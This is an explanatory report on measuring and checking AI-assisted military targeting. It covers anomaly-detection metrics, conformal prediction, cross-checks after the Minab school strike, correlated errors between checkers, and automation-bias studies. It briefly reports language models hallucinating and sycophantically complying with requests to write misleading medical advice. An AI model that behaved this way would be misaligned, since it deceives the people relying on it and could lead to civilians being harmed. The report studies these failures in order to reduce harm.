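Distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ)

S describes how much the features normally vary, and how they vary together. Suppose one feature were a vehicle's length. A lorry two metres longer than average would be unremarkable if the standard deviation for lorries were two metres, but it would be four standard deviations from the average if the standard deviation were half a metre. Real features are seldom this easy to interpret. If the network gives a crane nearly the same features as a launcher, the distance will be small and the test won't flag it.

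Researchers usually compare these scores by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false alarms at every threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) equivalently defines AUROC as the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar example scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. A test no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

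A deployed system has to work at one threshold, so researchers also report FPR95, a false-positive rate at a 95 per cent setting. The literature uses "positive" in two opposite ways, neither of which means a military target. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar examples pass, then report the share of unfamiliar ones that also pass. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software that learns by trial and error, sets the threshold to catch 95 per cent of anomalies, then reports the share of normal cases it wrongly flags. An FPR95 of 30 per cent could therefore mean that the test passes 30 per cent of unfamiliar images, or that it sends 30 per cent of ordinary ones to a person.

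A respectable AUROC can go with a poor result at the threshold. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width. The two kinds of FPR95 are then equal, and each AUROC corresponds to one value:

| AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

On these assumptions, even a test with an AUROC of 0.90 fails to flag 43 of every 100 unfamiliar images. *OOD-RL-Bench* found a similar gap in practice, with Mahalanobis distance giving weak results at the threshold even where its AUROC was useful for particular kinds of anomaly. That benchmark did not test images, so it is better evidence for the general warning than for any particular figure.

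Tightening the threshold soon creates too much work. Whitworth said the agency was sifting millions of detections a day in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025). If a test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of one million familiar detections, analysts would have 50,000 extra cases a day, which would take about 139 hours to check at ten seconds each. Most flags will also be false alarms when unfamiliar images are rare, so *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends also measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes account of the share of flags that are correct.

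None of these measures shows when an object detector misses an unknown object altogether, because a test can score an object only after the detector has put a box around it. In a targeting system, the missed object could be a bus parked beside the launcher. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out this limitation in AUROC and FPR95, and recommends measures that count how many unknown objects the detector both located and marked as unknown.

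Researchers have begun to test these methods on overhead imagery. Lehmann and colleagues describe TARDIS, a detector that checks a model's internal activations for shift. Ekim and colleagues, who developed it, tested it in 17 set-ups using EuroSAT, a collection of satellite land-cover images, and xBD, which shows buildings before and after disasters. They did not study whether the classifier's confidence stayed calibrated under those shifts. Detecting changed conditions is useful on its own, because a force can then stop relying on a model until someone has retested it.

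### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

A warning has little value unless it triggers a response, such as abstention, in which the model declines to answer and passes the case to a person. The model abstains when its confidence score falls below a threshold or its unfamiliarity score rises above one. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

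If confidence is informative, risk falls as the model answers fewer cases. The invented figures below compare one model in clear weather and in cloud:

| The model answers | Coverage, clear | Risk, clear | Coverage, cloud | Risk, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 100% | 9% | 100% | 82% |
| At 80% confidence or more | 85% | 4% | 80% | 81% |
| At 95% confidence or more | 60% | 1% | 50% | 80% |

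In clear weather, referring 40 per cent of cases to people cuts the error rate from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. In cloud, referring half of the cases barely reduces the error rate, because the model's confidence scores are as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

Lehmann and colleagues observed this kind of failure on satellite and aerial images. At the highest cloud severity, average accuracy fell to 15 per cent, but the models stayed so confident that they abstained on almost nothing. The Air Force program's predictions were all at 90 per cent confidence, so a threshold of 80 per cent would also have let them all through, even though three-quarters were wrong.

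Developers often choose the threshold once, on images from the training conditions, and keep it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that such a threshold does not guarantee any particular miss rate once conditions change. A safer design would combine confidence with other evidence about conditions, such as measured cloud cover, and refer the case if either the confidence or the conditions were poor. Lehmann and colleagues describe SHRUG-FM, which works roughly this way for mapping floods, landslides and burn scars. It combines physical clues about the location with the model's own uncertainty and a check for unfamiliar features.

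What happens after the model abstains matters as much as the threshold for abstaining. If the software labels an unidentified object a "possible target", abstaining may increase the danger. The object has to stay off the target list until somebody identifies it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Its inputs are a trained model, a set of labelled images that the model did not train on, and a target such as 90 per cent. The guarantee is that the set for a new image will contain the right label at least that often:

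P(right label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the tolerated failure rate, 0.1 for a 90 per cent target. The procedure first gives each of the n calibration images a score that measures how badly the model did. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right label. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one at position k:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

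With 99 calibration images and a 90 per cent target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off q is the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than q. If q is 0.70, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30 per cent. If the model gives an image probabilities of 55 per cent for launcher, 35 per cent for lorry and 10 per cent for bus, the set is {launcher, lorry}. A system can call an analyst whenever the set has more than one label.

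The guarantee follows if the new image and the 99 calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The score for the new image's right label is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 90 per cent chance that it ranks in the first 90 and therefore does not exceed q. Ties can only raise that chance. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds even for a bad one, though a bad model will produce larger sets. The method does need enough calibration images. With 99, a 99.5 per cent target would require the 100th smallest score, which does not exist, and the method would have to return every label.

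The guarantee applies to the average over all images, so coverage can be much lower for rare objects. Suppose 900 of 1,000 vehicles are lorries and 100 are ambulances. If the sets contain the right label for 855 lorries and 45 ambulances, overall coverage is 90 per cent, but the sets miss the right label for 55 of the 100 ambulances. Developers can calibrate each class separately if they have enough labelled ambulances.

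Even when 90 per cent of a model's answers include the right label, its single-label answers can be wrong more than 10 per cent of the time, and these are the answers an analyst is least likely to question. Suppose the model gives one label to 60 of 100 images and two labels to the other 40. If all 40 pairs include the right label, the ten errors all fall among the 60 single labels, and 17 per cent of those are wrong.

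The proof assumes only that calibration images and new images are exchangeable, and distribution shift violates that assumption. For example, calibration images taken from an oblique angle are not exchangeable with new ones taken from overhead. Had the cut-off of 0.70 been applied to the Air Force program, a label would have needed a probability of at least 30 per cent to enter the prediction set. When the program was wrong at 90 per cent confidence, the right label had at most 10 per cent, so the set would have held only the wrong label. If all its predictions had that confidence, coverage would have been 25 per cent instead of the promised 90.

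Statisticians can restore the guarantee for some shifts by giving more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new conditions. To do this exactly, they need to know how much more common each kind of image has become, and the link between images and labels must stay the same. Reweighting can't correct for snow if no calibration image shows it.

An opponent can also cause a shift on purpose, and may try to deceive both the recogniser and the test for unfamiliar images. Good performance in bad weather is therefore not evidence that the system can withstand deliberate deception.

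### A clear picture under the wrong label

All these methods can work correctly and still miss an error like the one at Minab. Suppose a satellite takes a sharp picture, in good light, of an ordinary two-storey building that is listed as a barracks in the target record. A model labels it "building" with 99 per cent confidence, and every other model in the ensemble gives the same label. The energy and distance scores are normal because the training data held thousands of similar roofs. The conformal set contains only "building", which is correct. None of these calculations includes the record's description of who uses the building, so they can't detect an error in it.

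Developers could instead train a model to recognise barracks, using target records as labels, but an outdated record would then label a school as "barracks" in the training data. The calibration images might come from the same records. Suppose that 68 of 1,000 buildings recorded as barracks have changed use without changing much on the outside, and the model labels all 1,000 as barracks with 99 per cent confidence. An evaluator who checks the model's labels against the records will find no mistakes and calculate an ECE of 0.01. The conformal prediction guarantee will also hold, but it will only mean that the prediction set usually contains the recorded label, whether or not that label is correct.

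An official told Defense One (2025) that "you're always looking for some corroboration" before confirming an identification. Another photograph of the same roof, or another model trained on the same records, would provide very little corroboration for this building.

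## Checking a proposed target against other evidence

A cross-check compares a proposed target with evidence that was not used to propose it. Tests for unfamiliar images only show whether an image resembles the training data, but a cross-check can expose a mistake in the target record, such as when a building listed as a barracks has the same address as a clinic.

### Checking one site record

Suppose a compound at the edge of town is still listed as a barracks, although the army left four years ago and a clinic moved in. With or without software, a reviewer could check the record as follows.

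The reviewer starts with the age of each source. The last edit to the record, in March, only corrected a coordinate. The evidence that soldiers live at the proposed target consists of a nine-year-old photograph, an eight-year-old report from an informant, and a summary that an analyst wrote two years ago. If the analyst relied on the informant's report, the newest evidence is eight years old, and the record has two sources instead of three. Software can help by dating each claim separately and tracing each citation back to the original observation.

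Next comes a comparison of old and new imagery, known as change detection. The simplest method aligns two pictures of the same place, subtracts one from the other, and marks a pixel as changed if:

|new brightness − old brightness| > threshold

If ordinary variation follows a bell curve and the threshold is three standard deviations, about 0.27 per cent of unchanged pixels will be flagged as changed, or 2,700 in an image of a million pixels. Shadows, seasons and differences in camera angle add more. Software therefore looks for flagged pixels that form a shape. If each pixel covers 50 centimetres, a new wall 60 metres long appears as a line of about 120 pixels. Newer methods train a neural network on pairs of images in which people have marked the real changes, so it learns to ignore shadows and crops.

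The choice of the older picture matters as much as the method. At Minab, a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Livingstone cites, and the playground was visible by 2018. If planners had compared the imagery they reportedly used, from about 2019, with a picture from February 2026, they might have found no relevant change. A picture from 2012 would have been a much better baseline. In general, the older picture should date from the last time someone had good evidence of the site's use.

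The reviewer then searches maps, business listings, school websites and social media. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to people. This check might have helped at Minab, where Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media. But a village clinic may have neither, and an opponent could create a fake listing to protect a depot. A listing is therefore a good reason to hold a target and investigate further, but the lack of one proves little, as the search for embassies in Belgrade showed.

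Matching these sources to the record by name can fail. News reports spell the Minab school's name both Shajareh and Shajarah Tayyebeh, and Albergotti calls the military complex Sayyid al-Shuhada, so a search for only the complex's name could miss the school. Searching by location avoids that problem but needs a suitable radius. The school was less than 100 yards from the naval installation, so a search within 50 metres of a single point on the base could have missed it. Rounding a latitude to three decimal places can also move a point by about 55 metres. It is safer to outline the whole site and search for everything inside or near it.

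The reviewer also looks for facts that would disqualify the target, because much of the evidence for a barracks would also be present if the site were something else. Suppose 93 of 100 records like this one are still right, and the other seven sites have been converted to another use. If trucks are as common at converted sites as at barracks, seeing trucks leaves the chance that the site is a barracks at 93 per cent. If play markings are 50 times as common at converted sites, seeing them lowers that chance to about 21 per cent. A reviewer who looks only for support for the existing classification will find the trucks and may never look for the markings.

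If the reviewer finds a serious conflict, the target should come off the strike list until an analyst resolves the conflict. The analyst might call someone who knows the town, request a new picture from a lower angle, or ask a health agency about the clinic. If the building is a clinic, someone has to correct its function in the authoritative database, add it to the no-strike list, and find any target lists that staff copied from the old record, since the building could reappear as a barracks from one of those copies. If it is a barracks, the analyst should record the new evidence and its date so that the next reviewer doesn't have to repeat the work.

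### What changed in Maven after the Minab strike

In September 2026, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* relayed Bloomberg reporting that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added open-source information about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

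These changes closely match the steps above, but the public evidence for them is thin. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites a source who told Bloomberg that Palantir's new tools "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". 72news.ru gives a similar outline, but it relays the same Bloomberg reporting through a Russian news agency, so it is not independent confirmation.

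These accounts do not report any results, such as how many records the software has re-examined, how many flags it has raised, or how many targets analysts have removed because of it. They also don't give the new limit on the age of imagery or identify who may waive it. Some defence officials and outside experts still think that wrong or outdated intelligence could cause another deadly mistake.

The timing of the changes is also unclear. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. If the new checks were introduced that late, the US had already struck most of the original list.

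Maven reportedly cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. If an analyst sees a flag and takes a school off one strike list, the main record might still classify it as a naval facility, and another headquarters could then nominate it again. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not add or remove targets independently. This leaves the decision to people, but a flagged target could stay on the list if nobody acts on the flag.

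Letting software rewrite the database is risky, because a bad automatic correction could label a hospital as a barracks. As a compromise, the software could submit a proposed correction with its evidence, and every system that uses the record could mark it as disputed until an analyst decides. Staff could then see that the record is in doubt without having to trust the software's correction.

### Language models as checkers

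Much of the evidence in a cross-check is text, such as reports, listings and web pages in several languages. Language models can read far more of it than analysts can. No one has published tests of these models on real target records, but experiments from 2025 tested similar skills. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are out of date, but the kinds of failure seen in those experiments are still worth testing for.

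The closest civilian comparison may be Wikipedia, another large collection of entries that people update at different times. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani et al., 2025) describes CLAIRE, a tool that searches for passages contradicting a given claim and shows them to an editor. Experienced editors found 64.7 per cent more inconsistencies in the same amount of time when they used CLAIRE. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there.

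The results were much weaker without people: the best fully automatic system had an AUROC of 0.751, where chance would give 0.5. If the scores for contradictory and consistent claims followed bell curves of equal width, catching 90 per cent of contradictions at that AUROC would mean wrongly flagging about 63 per cent of consistent claims. These results support using such software to find passages for an analyst, but they are a poor basis for letting it clear targets.

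Geolocation, or working out where someone took a picture, could help connect a school's social media photos to a compound. In *Have LLMs Finally Mastered Geolocation?* (2025), Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, gave 20 AI models the same 25 travel photos. Only three, all from OpenAI, did better than Google Lens, an image-search tool. But travel photos have street signs and landscapes that a classroom photo may lack, and naming the right town is not enough when a school and a naval base are less than 100 yards apart. An analyst would still need to match a wall or a roofline to a satellite image.

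A language model can also invent facts when it doesn't know the answer. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compared two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 per cent of them and got 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent and got only 26 per cent wrong, with nearly the same share of right answers. A checker that falsely reports a school wastes an analyst's time, but one that falsely reports that a building was recently confirmed as a barracks could get people killed. One safeguard is to make the model quote a passage for every claim and use ordinary software to confirm that the passage exists in the source. An analyst then has to check that the passage supports the claim.

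Another problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person asking. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write misleading medical advice, such as telling people to replace a branded drug with its generic version because the brand was unsafe. Some models complied with every request, even though they could identify the two names as the same drug. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and prompted them to recall the relevant facts first, the best models rejected more than nine in ten requests.

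The same could happen if an officer asks a model to confirm that a site is a naval facility. A better check would be to give the model the coordinates without the classification, ask what is there, and then compare the answer with the record. The reporter Katrina Manson says in GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine* that the Pentagon knows about sycophancy and hallucination but does "not yet have sufficient fixes".

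### When two checks share a blind spot

Like the models in an ensemble, two checks are much better than one only if they tend to miss different things. Suppose each check misses a fraction m of bad targets, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. Then:

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

The m² is the chance that both miss if they are independent. The rest is the covariance, the extra chance of missing together. It equals the correlation multiplied by m(1 − m), which is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability m. If each check misses 10 per cent of bad targets, the results are:

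| Correlation between misses | Both checks miss | Chance that one misses when the other has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.5 could arise if one check repeats the other's result for half of the bad targets and works independently on the rest. If both checks miss exactly the same bad targets, running both catches no more of them than running one.

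Adding more checks may not solve this, because they can all miss the same bad targets. Suppose each database check misses 10 per cent of bad targets, including 5 per cent that are clinics no database or website mentions, and that the checks fail independently on the rest. Two checks together would miss about 5.3 per cent and three just over 5 per cent, but no number of database checks could bring the figure below 5. A phone call to someone in the town might, because that person may know about the clinic.

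In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students write 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The versions were individually reliable over a million test cases. But several failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

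Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying a second model from another vendor therefore gives less protection against errors than it might seem to.

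Maven may make independent checks harder. The Pentagon's AI chief says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems. Using one platform could have prevented the failure to share the 2019 remarks about Minab. But one faulty import could also give the target list, the map and the checker the same wrong classification. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, design flaws can easily cause outsized problems.

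The risk is greater if the same language model proposes a target and reviews it. Livingstone reports that Claude ranked targets in Maven and also drafted legal justifications for strikes. A reviewer that starts from such a draft may inherit its assumptions. A more independent reviewer would work from the original sources and would not see the draft, the ranking or the proposed classification until it had reached its own answer.

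### Why most flags would be false alarms

When bad targets are rare, as the rocket launchers were among the 10,000 vehicles, a check can raise more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are bad, and a check flags 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 980. It catches 18 bad targets, misses two and raises 98 false alarms, so only about one in six of its 116 flags is correct.

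The check would still be useful, because analysts who examined 116 targets at random would expect to find only two or three of the bad ones. But a tired analyst who has dismissed five flags in a row may be inclined to dismiss the sixth, even if it marks the school.

Using two checks raises a further choice. A force can hold a target if either check flags it, or only if both do. If the checks have the same error rates as before and their errors are independent, the results for the 1,000 targets are:

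| When the force holds a target | Bad targets held | Good targets held | Share of holds that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags it | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Either of two checks flags it | 19.8 | 186 | 10% |
| Both checks flag it | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |

Requiring both flags before holding a target cuts the number of holds from 206 to 26, but raises the average number of bad targets let through from 0.2 to 3.8. For fixed sites that have been on file for years, holding on either flag is usually the better rule, because a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time, while a strike on a school that the check missed can kill more than a hundred people.

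But resolving the flags takes a lot of extra work. If each one takes half an hour, 116 flags take 58 hours. Centcom's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one before the strike, according to NDTV. Ten people could finish in about six hours, but one person would need more than seven eight-hour days. The flags would come from a list of targets no longer than the one US forces struck on the war's first day.

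Other staff could share the work, but Palantir promotes Maven partly as a way to use fewer of them. Palantir architect Chad Wahlquist said he had seen figures in which 20 intelligence officers did targeting work that would normally take 2,000, according to Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. If those 20 officers did nothing else, they could clear 116 flags in about three hours. A less accurate check, with the AUROC of the Wikipedia system, would raise about 630 flags to catch 18 of the 20 bad targets, or roughly 16 hours of work for each officer.

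### Would these checks have caught the Minab error?

Albergotti argues that software would probably have caught the error, and the argument is strong as far as finding the school goes. There were so many public traces of the school that a check could have missed several and still flagged the target. Running an image comparison on every target would also mean that a reviewer didn't have to notice something odd first.

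It is less clear that a flag would have stopped the strike. The 2019 remarks were already a kind of flag, and neither they nor the later reviews led anyone to correct the record. On the eve of the war, a new warning would have competed for attention with perhaps a hundred false ones.

The search also looks easier in hindsight than it was, because everyone now knows which building to look up. Centcom could test the claim by running Maven's new checks on the database as it stood on 27 February, using only images and web pages from before that date. The test would show whether the software flags the school and how many other sites it flags.

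Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies current military tasks can "speed up that type of error". But he also wants militaries to ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, which they rarely do. A search for disqualifying facts might challenge a false assumption, so his warning is a reason to build it well and to check the results of strikes afterwards.

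### Safer targets or a faster tempo

Better checks can also lead commanders to approve more strikes. Suppose 2 per cent of proposed targets are bad and human review misses 10 per cent of those. For every 1,000 targets, two mistaken strikes go ahead. Adding a software check that also misses 10 per cent lowers that to 1.1 if its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the human reviewers. If commanders then trust the list more and strike about 1,820 targets instead of 1,000, the number of mistaken strikes returns to two. It would take a tenfold increase to cancel the benefit if the two checks erred independently, while a software check that missed the same bad targets as the reviewers would provide no benefit.

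There is no public evidence that the changes to Maven have had this effect, but its makers and users often present speed as a main benefit. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quotes a March interview in which Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that one person had done the planning for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. If that person worked 80 hours over the two weeks, each target would have taken less than two and a half minutes. At the flag rate in the example, 2,000 targets would produce 232 flags, which would take 116 hours to resolve, longer than all the planning.

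Feldstein told O'Connor that operators already have very little time to make sure targets are legitimate, and expects mistakes to follow. One solution is to limit planned strikes to the number of targets analysts can properly check. If they can check 200 a day, commanders can approve at most 200 planned targets that day, however many the software proposes.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece by Brian Hudson, objects that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly after grave civilian harm. A pause would be particularly useful after an error like the one at Minab, because one wrong record can help analysts find others that may be wrong too. They could search for every target with the same outdated imagery, the same kind of unlinked remark or a newly divided compound, and hold those targets before commanders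 approve the next day's list.

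## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Holding a target for review prevents a mistaken strike only if the reviewer finds the mistake. Suppose the software has ranked the compound at the edge of town highly as a barracks, but it is now a clinic. To discover this, the reviewer needs time to look, evidence that the software did not select, and the skill to read that evidence. The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the strike.

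A reviewer needs all four of these. One with a free hour but only the software's one-page summary can check little more than whether the summary is consistent with itself. Someone with no training in satellite imagery may see painted play markings without recognising them. An analyst who recognises a school but can't take it off the list can only leave a remark, as one did about Minab in 2019. If a force supplies each of the four for 90 per cent of its targets, and each is independent of the others, only about 66 per cent of targets get all four.

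Devitt argues that people are to blame for a decision only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to choose, though those who kept themselves uninformed can still be to blame. Devitt also warns that after a mistake, society is likely to punish the operator, while the people who built and deployed the system face little accountability.

### Review time and civilian-harm staff

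The average time available per target is the number of reviewers times the hours each works, divided by the number of targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The number of reviewers in the table is an assumption, as are the 12 hours each worked and the 1,000 targets they had to check in one day.

| Reviewers (assumed) | Average time per target |
|---|---|
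| 1 | 43 seconds |
| 10 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 14 minutes |
| 170 | 2 hours |

Hegseth cut civilian-harm staff across the Pentagon by about 90 per cent, leaving fewer than 20 people, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by NDTV. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

Even the full team could not have checked 1,000 targets properly in a day. But these were mostly planned targets, which staff can review before a war. Over four 40-hour weeks, ten people splitting the work would have had 96 minutes for each target, and one person would have had less than ten minutes.

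Reviewers can also spend more time on the riskiest targets. With 20 people and one day, they could spend five minutes on each of 900 targets and have 99 minutes for each of the 100 riskiest. They could sensibly choose those 100 by the age of the evidence and the distance to the nearest homes, but not by the record's description of the site, because that description may be wrong.

No rule required anyone to use the time. Target vetting and review by a civilian-harm specialist were both optional, although officials said the specialist's review could have reduced the risk to civilians, according to NDTV. Staff are likely to drop optional checks first when a deadline approaches.

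At the congressional hearing that Oliverio covered, held on 16 September 2026, witnesses doubted that human approval is enough. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing is better evidence of outside experts' concerns than of how reviews work. A week later, Briseño's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers had written to defence officials, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that this may have led to faulty operations.

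### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers with enough time may still defer to the software. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

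| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

With two possible answers, 41 per cent is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants had seen a reminder that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it was fallible.

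However, participants could not check the robot's answer, because the mark was gone. They rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100, so following advice can be reasonable. Suppose someone is right 72 per cent of the time and wrongly believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. Given that belief, they should expect the robot to be right in about 61 per cent of their disagreements (odds of 0.28 × 0.8 to 0.72 × 0.2). Their mistake is to overestimate the robot's accuracy. Participants had no evidence of how accurate the robot was, but the online group still rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

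Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise. The experiments are good evidence that people defer when they are unsure and can't check, but do not give an error rate for trained analysts.

How much people know about AI also affects how much they defer to it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, who were asked to identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most background. A short course could therefore make reviewers worse if it leaves them familiar with the software but not with its failures. The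 study is weaker evidence about real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered its questions about AI correctly.

#### A test with West Point cadets

Two of the same researchers then helped run the experiment with future officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets tested at the US Military Academy in May 2025 with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could check the advice against a visual guide.

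When the AI was wrong in those easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets' lower rate is encouraging, but it does not show that military training was the cause, because the cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI and were better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public.

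By the study's count, both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so the figure would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

Cadets and civilians were both misled far less often than Holbrook's participants. The rates are not directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the robot disagreed with the participant. But part of the gap is probably because people in the aircraft task could check the advice themselves, which is a reason to give reviewers the original evidence as well as the software's conclusion.

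#### How far the results carry over

Real reviewers may be better or worse than these participants at catching errors. They have more training, but they work long shifts with a commander waiting, while the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes. The advice in both experiments was wrong about half the time, whereas a deployed system may be right for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but its users may be less likely to notice them.

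The aircraft experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the software gave no warning. Errors of omission may matter more for Minab, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence and may have taken the lack of a warning to mean the intelligence was current.

People may be warier of a machine's moral advice than of its factual claims. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants often doubted a robot adviser, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." A reviewer with that attitude might reject the software's judgment that a strike justifies six civilian deaths, yet accept its estimate that only six civilians are present. People may also act differently under pressure than their written comments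 about trust suggest.

### The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The Patriot's software classified radar tracks by programmed criteria instead of learning from examples, but its crews also had to decide when to trust a classification.

On 22 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and fired in self-defence. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. In the other case, a battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

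The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed these cases and a third, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. It found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries often lacked data from other radars. The Patriot's operation was also largely automatic, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

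With that many flights and 60 Patriot units, the system could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If it made two million, an error rate of one in a million would produce two mistakes. A crew might never see such an error in training, so it would have reason to think the software was always right.

British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the Tornado's loss had no single cause and that the aircraft's identification equipment had failed. The battery's crew therefore lacked one of the few pieces of evidence that could have contradicted the computer.

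Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for designing systems around the people who use them, traces the incidents to decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify tracks, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. Training relied on rote drills, and inexperienced people often held key posts. An Army inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. US units fired in 11 engagements, two of which (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft.

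Skills also faded through lack of use. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and as a result some of the skills officers needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

Patriot crews face time pressure more like that of a strike on a moving car than a strike on a building that has been on file for years. The organisational failures apply better to strikes on such buildings. Patriot users believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles, and some Centcom staff reportedly believed that Maven would catch outdated records. In both cases, users trusted software to do something that nobody had shown it could do reliably.

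### Would reviewers do better without AI?

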